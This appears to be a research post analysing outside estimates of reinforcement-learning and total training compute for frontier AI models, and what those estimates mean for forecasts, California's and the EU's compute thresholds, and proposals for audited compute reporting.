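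For the models it covers, the statement means that RL took less than 10^26 FLOP minus the compute used for pretraining, so the limit on RL depends on the ratio between the two. If RL used as much compute as pretraining, it took less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, in which RL takes 10–200% as much compute as pretraining, would put the limit between 9 × 10^24 and 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The statement sets no lower limit, so a Claude model with 10^23 FLOP of RL would fit it as well as one with 5 × 10^25.

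The statement can also be used to check the method based on fleet size. The ceiling from Anthropic's whole fleet, 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP for three months, is more than 90 times the disclosed limit of 10^26, so it was valid but nearly useless. A less rigorous calculation did better. It assumed that half the fleet worked on R&D, that 9.6% of that half worked on one final run, and that utilisation was 5–20%. This gives 2 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the run, all below the limit. The result is only weak evidence for the method, because the 9.6% comes from OpenAI's spending in 2024 and the true totals could still be far from the range.

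### Which models, and which operations?

In the phrase "most of the Claude models", a small Haiku model counts as much as the largest Fable, and Anthropic has not named the exceptions. Within hours of the announcement, backslashN slightly changed its scope by summarising it as a claim about Anthropic's "frontier models, for the most part". Nesov replied that McCandlish's sentence was about most of the models released in 2026. Under that wording, all of the largest models could be above 10^26, provided at least some of the others had advanced the frontier when they came out.

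Nesov thought that Opus 5.5, like Mythos and Fable, could well be above 10^26 FLOP. He put Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below that level. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the statement does not strictly apply to it, although it may share a base model with later versions.

Pretraining loss does not help much in sorting the models. According to 机器之心, Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than Fable 5 (0.243 against 0.250), even though the Opus line is smaller. Anthropic had probably found better training methods by the time it trained Opus 5.5. The same report says Kaplan thinks loss predicts capability much better than total compute does, because improved algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without a training run above 10^26 FLOP.

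It is also unclear how Anthropic counts compute, and for some models this could matter as much as the choice of model. Nesov suspects that several recent Claude models are earlier ones with more pretraining. For example, he guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 trained for longer. The compute "to train" such a model could reasonably include the original pretraining or only the addition. He also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the outputs of the larger Mythos 5. Only some counting rules would include the compute used to generate those outputs in Opus's total. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company's total includes discarded rollouts or judge models.

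### Nesov's estimate for Opus

If the Opus 4 models are among those below 10^26 FLOP, Nesov's original guess of 3 × 10^26 8-bit FLOP for their pretraining was too high by a factor of at least three, and by more if RL took up a sizeable part of the total. His use of 8-bit FLOP doesn't fully explain the gap, because that much computation would take the same chip time as 1.5 × 10^26 16-bit FLOP, which is still above 10^26.

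His reply to backslashN revises the estimate in two steps. He first considers what would follow if pretraining had taken a quarter of the compute. With r training tokens for each active parameter, a model with N active parameters sees rN tokens, and its pretraining takes

6 × N × rN = 6rN²

Compute therefore grows with the square of the model's size, so a quarter of the compute means half as many parameters. To keep Anthropic's profit margin where he believes it is, Nesov then has to assume that the chips serving such a small model run at about 30% utilisation instead of 60–70%.

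He seems to have thought that was too low, because his revised guess is a compromise. Halving the tokens per parameter allows a larger model for the same compute, so the serving utilisation only has to fall to about 40%. The middle column of the table shows the first step, with the token count and compute calculated from the formula.

| | Original guess | A quarter of the compute | Revised guess |
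|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, FLOP | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.6 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 325 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 39 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Utilisation when serving | 60–70% | about 30% | about 40% |
| Training format | 8-bit | not specified | 16-bit |
| Training cluster, H100s | 50,000 | not specified | 25,000 |

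The cost of serving a token is roughly proportional to active parameters divided by utilisation. That ratio is between about 1,000 and 1,100 billion in all three columns, so the revision leaves Nesov's view of Anthropic's costs almost unchanged. This makes the new guess coherent but hard to confirm, because one cannot tell from prices and margins whether a developer is running a large model on well-used chips or a smaller one on badly used chips.

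Much of the drop comes from Nesov's switch to assuming 16-bit training. He had expected 8-bit training partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, which he took as a sign that Nvidia was betting on 8-bit. He assumed about three months of training at 40% utilisation both times, but his new guess has half as many chips, each running at half its 8-bit speed, which gives a quarter of the operations. Nesov therefore thinks he was wrong by a factor of two in chips and a factor of four in FLOP.

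If an Opus 4 model took 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, the new figure, and less than 10^26 in total, then RL and everything else after pretraining took less than 2.7 × 10^25, or 37% of the pretraining compute. This limit is tighter than the one Anthropic's statement gives by itself, but it holds only if Nesov's guess is right, and he chose that guess to fit the statement. If the model was smaller or trained on fewer tokens, RL could have taken most of the total.

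Nesov also lowered his forecast for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. He now expects about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit, down from 6 × 10^27 in 8-bit. This is the same fourfold reduction, so if his reading of Opus is wrong, the new forecast probably is too. For Fable 5.0, he considers 3 × 10^26 FLOP possible. He estimates that training methods introduced in 2026 could reach the same level with about a third of that, or 10^26.

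### Other forecasts and reactions

Extrapolating from Anthropic's spending could have led to an error much like Nesov's. The midpoint of Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total compute is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to You, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold each year, from $433 million in 2023. At that rate, it grew eightfold in the 18 months after the model's release in February 2025. Multiplying the midpoint by eight gives 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP for a typical model of August 2026. Most of that year's models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic must have spent much of the additional money on other things, such as research, serving customers or training more models.

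Reactions to the announcement suggest that many people had expected higher numbers. Faisal describes the figure as far below what outside estimates assumed, and 2001zhaozhao, commenting on backslashN's post, concluded that training a frontier model takes less compute than people had thought. Neither cites an earlier estimate for comparison. Not everyone expected very high numbers for every leading model, since Epoch AI doubted that GPT-5 had passed 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI has not published the figure needed to check whether Epoch AI was right.

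### Do the errors run in one direction?

McCandlish, who works at Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute the company needs to train Claude, according to IT之家. He is well placed to judge, since he knows the true figures and can read the public guesses. But he said that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use, and that it believes its own training is more efficient than theirs. If it is, an estimate three times too high for Claude might be about right for a rival's model.

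Anthropic's statement also gave only an upper limit, so it could show that a guess was too high but not that one was too low. If another forecaster had guessed 10^25 FLOP for an Opus model that really took 8 × 10^25, the guess would have been wrong by a factor of eight, more than Nesov's original guess, but the statement would have given the forecaster no reason to change it.

The disclosed figures may also be unrepresentative, because developers choose what to make public. A low figure suited both DeepSeek, which had built much of its reputation on doing more with fewer chips, and McCandlish, who was arguing that the size of a training run is a poor measure of how fast AI is advancing. A developer whose runs were larger than outsiders believed might see no benefit in correcting them. The nearest thing to an underestimate on record may be SemiAnalysis's description of the labs' RL spending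 as generally small, which came soon before xAI advertised the scale of Grok 4's RL. But SemiAnalysis was describing the industry, and xAI gave a ratio rather than an amount.

The errors had different main causes, which makes it harder to correct for a bias. Erdil's came mostly from the batch size, which Nesov's estimate didn't use. Both probably overestimated how much useful work chips did, Erdil during RL and Nesov when serving customers. But that mistake raises FLOP estimates that start from chip-hours and lowers cost estimates that start from tokens, so it doesn't bias every estimate in the same direction.

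With only two cases, chance could also explain why both estimates were too high. If estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low, two independent ones would both be too high a quarter of the time. R1 is also the only case that tests an estimate of RL compute. Nesov's original figure was for pretraining and McCandlish's limit is for the total, so an outsider's estimate of Claude's RL compute could be wrong by a factor of 20 in either direction without contradicting anything Anthropic has disclosed.

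## Which forecasts and rules depend on these estimates?

In May 2025, Epoch AI used its estimates of RL compute to predict when progress in reasoning models might slow. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, released four months apart, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year. Once RL compute caught up with that total, its growth would fall to about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI thought progress might slow too. If RL runs in May 2025 were about the size of R1's and grew tenfold every three to five months, they would probably catch up by 2026.

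### How a tenfold error changes the date

The time RL needs to catch up depends on the size of the gap, in orders of magnitude, and the speed at which it closes:

months = log₁₀(total ÷ RL) ÷ (1/k − 0.05)

Here k is the number of months in which RL compute grows tenfold, and 0.05 is the monthly growth of total compute in orders of magnitude. With Epoch AI's original estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1, total compute of 10^26 FLOP and k = 4, RL compute catches up with total compute after 11 months. The table also shows the results if the starting estimate is ten times too low or too high.

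| True RL compute in May 2025, FLOP | Months if k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | Date if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 | 4 | 6 | 8 | November 2025 |
| 6 × 10^23 | 8 | 11 | 15 | April 2026 |
| 6 × 10^22 | 11 | 16 | 22 | September 2026 |

A tenfold error moves the date by about five months. The growth rate matters at least as much, since raising k from 3 to 5 in the middle row delays the date by seven months.

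DeepSeek's later disclosures imply that R1's RL took 20 to 55 times less compute than Epoch AI had estimated. Starting from the corrected figure would move the forecast date to between November 2026 and January 2027. But R1 was probably not the largest RL run at the time. The estimated range for o3, 2 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, gives dates from August 2025 to about July 2026. In July 2025, xAI claimed to have run RL for Grok 4 at pretraining scale, which fits the early end of those dates. Even very poor estimates therefore change the forecast little, since a 150-fold range in FLOP shifts the date by less than a year.

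### Why faster progress in 2026 does not settle the question

AI progress sped up in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR showed that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February, and METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year. This faster progress does not necessarily mean that RL compute never hit the limit Epoch AI described.

Epoch AI's forecast was mainly about compute, and Epoch AI allowed that better data and algorithms might keep reasoning models improving after compute growth slowed. Pretraining loss does not measure RL. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, and that share of the acceleration would not require larger RL runs.

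Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80%. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that allowing for this lowers AI's own share of the acceleration to less than half. In one of his models, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. His argument concerns all R&D compute, so even if he is right, it does not show whether final RL runs grew.

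Anthropic's 10^26 FLOP limit is a more direct test. If RL compute had grown tenfold every four months from 6 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, a model released in September 2026 would have used about 6 × 10^27 FLOP for RL alone. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP in total, so their RL compute cannot have grown that fast from that level. The starting level does matter here, because the same growth from 10^22 FLOP would only just have reached the limit, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the actual starting level.

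### Ord's argument about diminishing returns

The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned how much further RL scaling can improve AI. He estimates that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to produce the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer. Epoch AI summarised and replied to his argument in February 2026.

Ord's estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale. Over a roughly 100-fold increase in compute, more inference raised the score from around 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. More RL raised it from around 33% to 66%, or about 16.5 points per tenfold increase. The RL slope is roughly half as steep, so RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference would therefore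 take a 10,000-fold increase in RL, or about 4,300-fold if the slope isn't rounded to half. Ord also compared o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5, and the results were broadly consistent with his estimate.

He argues that past RL gains were affordable because RL started from a very low base. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. If the two stages use equal compute, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. He also thinks RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Developers can spread the cost of training over many users, but someone has to pay for each long output.

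Epoch AI agreed with much of this, including that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But RL also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, so extra inference cannot always replace RL.

Epoch AI objected to the 10,000-fold figure mainly because the data are limited. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord had only a few points for estimating the slopes. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, which were much smaller than OpenAI's runs, their ScaleRL recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the slope in Ord's chart would cut his 10,000-fold requirement to about 100-fold.

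Epoch AI also doubted that high inference costs would last. OpenAI's o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold in a year. That is at the slow end of Epoch AI's overall estimate of a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, although it cautioned that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models.

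At that rate, the price of 100 times as much inference would fall to the original level in two to three years. Someone who can wait for a given capability would benefit, but someone who always needs the newest capability would still pay the high initial price each time. This part of the reply therefore limits Ord's conclusion more than it refutes it.

The absolute level of RL compute affects whether another 10,000-fold increase is affordable, but not Ord's ratio or the fall in prices. From the low end of the range for o3, that increase would take 2 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly what half of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 could buy. From the high end, it would take 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which a developer growing fourfold a year would need another three and a half years to afford. The low-base argument depends on the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute, which for GPT-5 could be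 anywhere from 10% to 200%.

### How the legal thresholds count RL

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". This total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the legal text on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Every operation counts equally, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to RL or by using 8-bit arithmetic.

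The definition does not mention discarded rollouts, judge models or training data written by another model, so it is unclear whether the compute used for them counts. Failed runs and small experiments seem to be excluded, because they are neither part of the model's training run nor modifications to the model.

The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, ten times lower than California's. The European Commission's general rule is that providers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which is broad enough to cover RL. The Commission also counts compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, so a model trained on data from a larger unreleased model could have a higher total in Europe than under a narrow reading of California's definition.

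RL compute determines whether a model is covered only if pretraining alone falls below the threshold and RL adds enough to reach it. If RL uses s times as much compute as pretraining, this happens when pretraining compute is between T/(1 + s) and T, where T is the threshold. With s = 2, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, that range starts at a third of the threshold. With s = 0.1, it includes only pretraining runs within about 9% of the threshold.

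By the earlier estimates, Cursor's Composer 2.5 falls between the two thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Pretraining its base model took an estimated 2.9 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds, and Cursor's further training brings the estimated total to between 1.9 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25. The much larger model that Cursor is training with SpaceXAI could take 2 × 10^26 FLOP or more, which would put it above both.

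### Could an outsider show that a model crosses the line?

Even without knowing anything about RL compute, an outsider can make a good case that many leading models exceed the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's pretraining used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If o3 started from that base, it was probably above the threshold before its RL began.

GPT-5's total training compute would exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if its RL took at least 186% as much compute as the 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP assumed for pretraining. If we treat Epoch AI's range of 10–200% as an 80% interval and assume a log-normal distribution, the chance of that is about 11%. Accounting for uncertainty about pretraining would change this figure. An outsider could use such a calculation to decide which models to examine more closely, but it would not prove that a developer had broken the law.

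Chip counts can show that a developer stayed below a compute threshold only if the developer is small. In three months at full use and 16-bit precision, about 13,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP, and 1,300 could perform 10^25. Every leading developer has far more. Cloud companies know how many chips their customers rent, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 places obligations only on model developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, also covered compute providers.

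By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. It must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, and whether developers can tell before training begins that it will be. The current definition also covers developers that intend to use enough compute, and an intention is even harder for outsiders to verify than a finished run.

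### The case for a lower threshold

Sam McCandlish used Anthropic's disclosure to argue that the 10^26 threshold misses capable models. According to IT之家, he said that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers.

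McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. This makes the proposal somewhat more credible, since Anthropic would be bringing more of its own models under regulation. The change would also make RL estimates less important for the largest models, many of which probably exceed 10^25 FLOP in pretraining alone, but the same difficulty would return for smaller models. If algorithms keep improving, a fixed threshold of 10^25 may also eventually miss capable models. McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of individual runs.

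Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each lab would commit not to pass a given level until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Loss is easier for a developer to measure than the effect of every RL task, but, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the RL stage. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss despite a 15.5-point difference in capability score, so a limit on loss alone would not have distinguished between them.

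California is also considering rules that rely less on the size of a training run. In November 2026, the state published recommendations for independent testing throughout training, emergency shutdown powers and authority to cap the use of AI to develop its successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Independent testers with access to training records could check RL compute directly.

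### Replacing estimates with reports

Anthropic already discloses some information about its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that in one week safety took about 6% of R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12%. These are shares of an undisclosed total, and neither isolates RL. Anthropic's stock-market filing gives a dollar figure for its compute, and Downing reports that less than a third of that spending went to serving customers, but the filing's breakdown does not show the cost of an RL run.

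Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report their compute use regularly and have outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development, short of switching off the chips, depends on these audited reports. Even a rule that does not mention compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally, is easy to evade if some of the company's chips are unmonitored.

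Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies could report their compute use. Each company would log the GPU-hours, chip type and time window of every workload. Entries for inference would also include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was used for training. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, separate work that improves capabilities from other work, and estimate how much compute sat idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with the likely error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the report.

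In an example from Larsen and Dean (2026), capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. Regulators or the companies themselves could then cap the research share. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year.

The public reports would not necessarily reveal RL compute. Dean and Larsen list rollouts under internal inference, with evaluations and coding agents, while weight updates would presumably count as R&D. The logs would be much more useful, because an auditor who could link a run's rollouts to its updates could add up the tokens and multiply by the model's known size, without guessing the batch size or utilisation. Checking a model against a legal threshold would require this extra step, because the thresholds apply to one model's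 FLOP and the reports cover a company's GPU-hours over two weeks.

Dean and Larsen list several weaknesses in their own proposal. Executives could lie, or staff could hide work from them. A company could run workloads on outside chips or classify capabilities research as something else, and the boundary between capabilities research and other work is hard to define. They think the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. They also want companies to report through a channel that carries legal liability for false statements, such as financial disclosures.

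An error of 6% may be small enough to verify a slowdown across a company, but a large run could still go undetected within it. If the error is 6% of all chips, it amounts to about 100,000 H100-equivalents in OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. At 5–20% utilisation, those chips could perform 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, which may be more than the total used to train most 2026 Claude models.

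International agreements would need stronger checks, because each side would have a reason to cheat and might not trust the other's auditors. David (in Somerville) (2026), who acknowledges that he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for such checks are not ready to deploy. This is less of an obstacle to a national scheme in which auditors can inspect a company's records.

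Anthropic's disclosure also raises a problem for plans that assume governments can monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, as backslashN pointed out the next day. Using 10^26 FLOP in three months at 30% utilisation takes about 43,000 H100s, but using 10^25 takes about 4,300. If capable models need less and less compute, reports from a few large companies will cover a shrinking share of the places where someone could train one.
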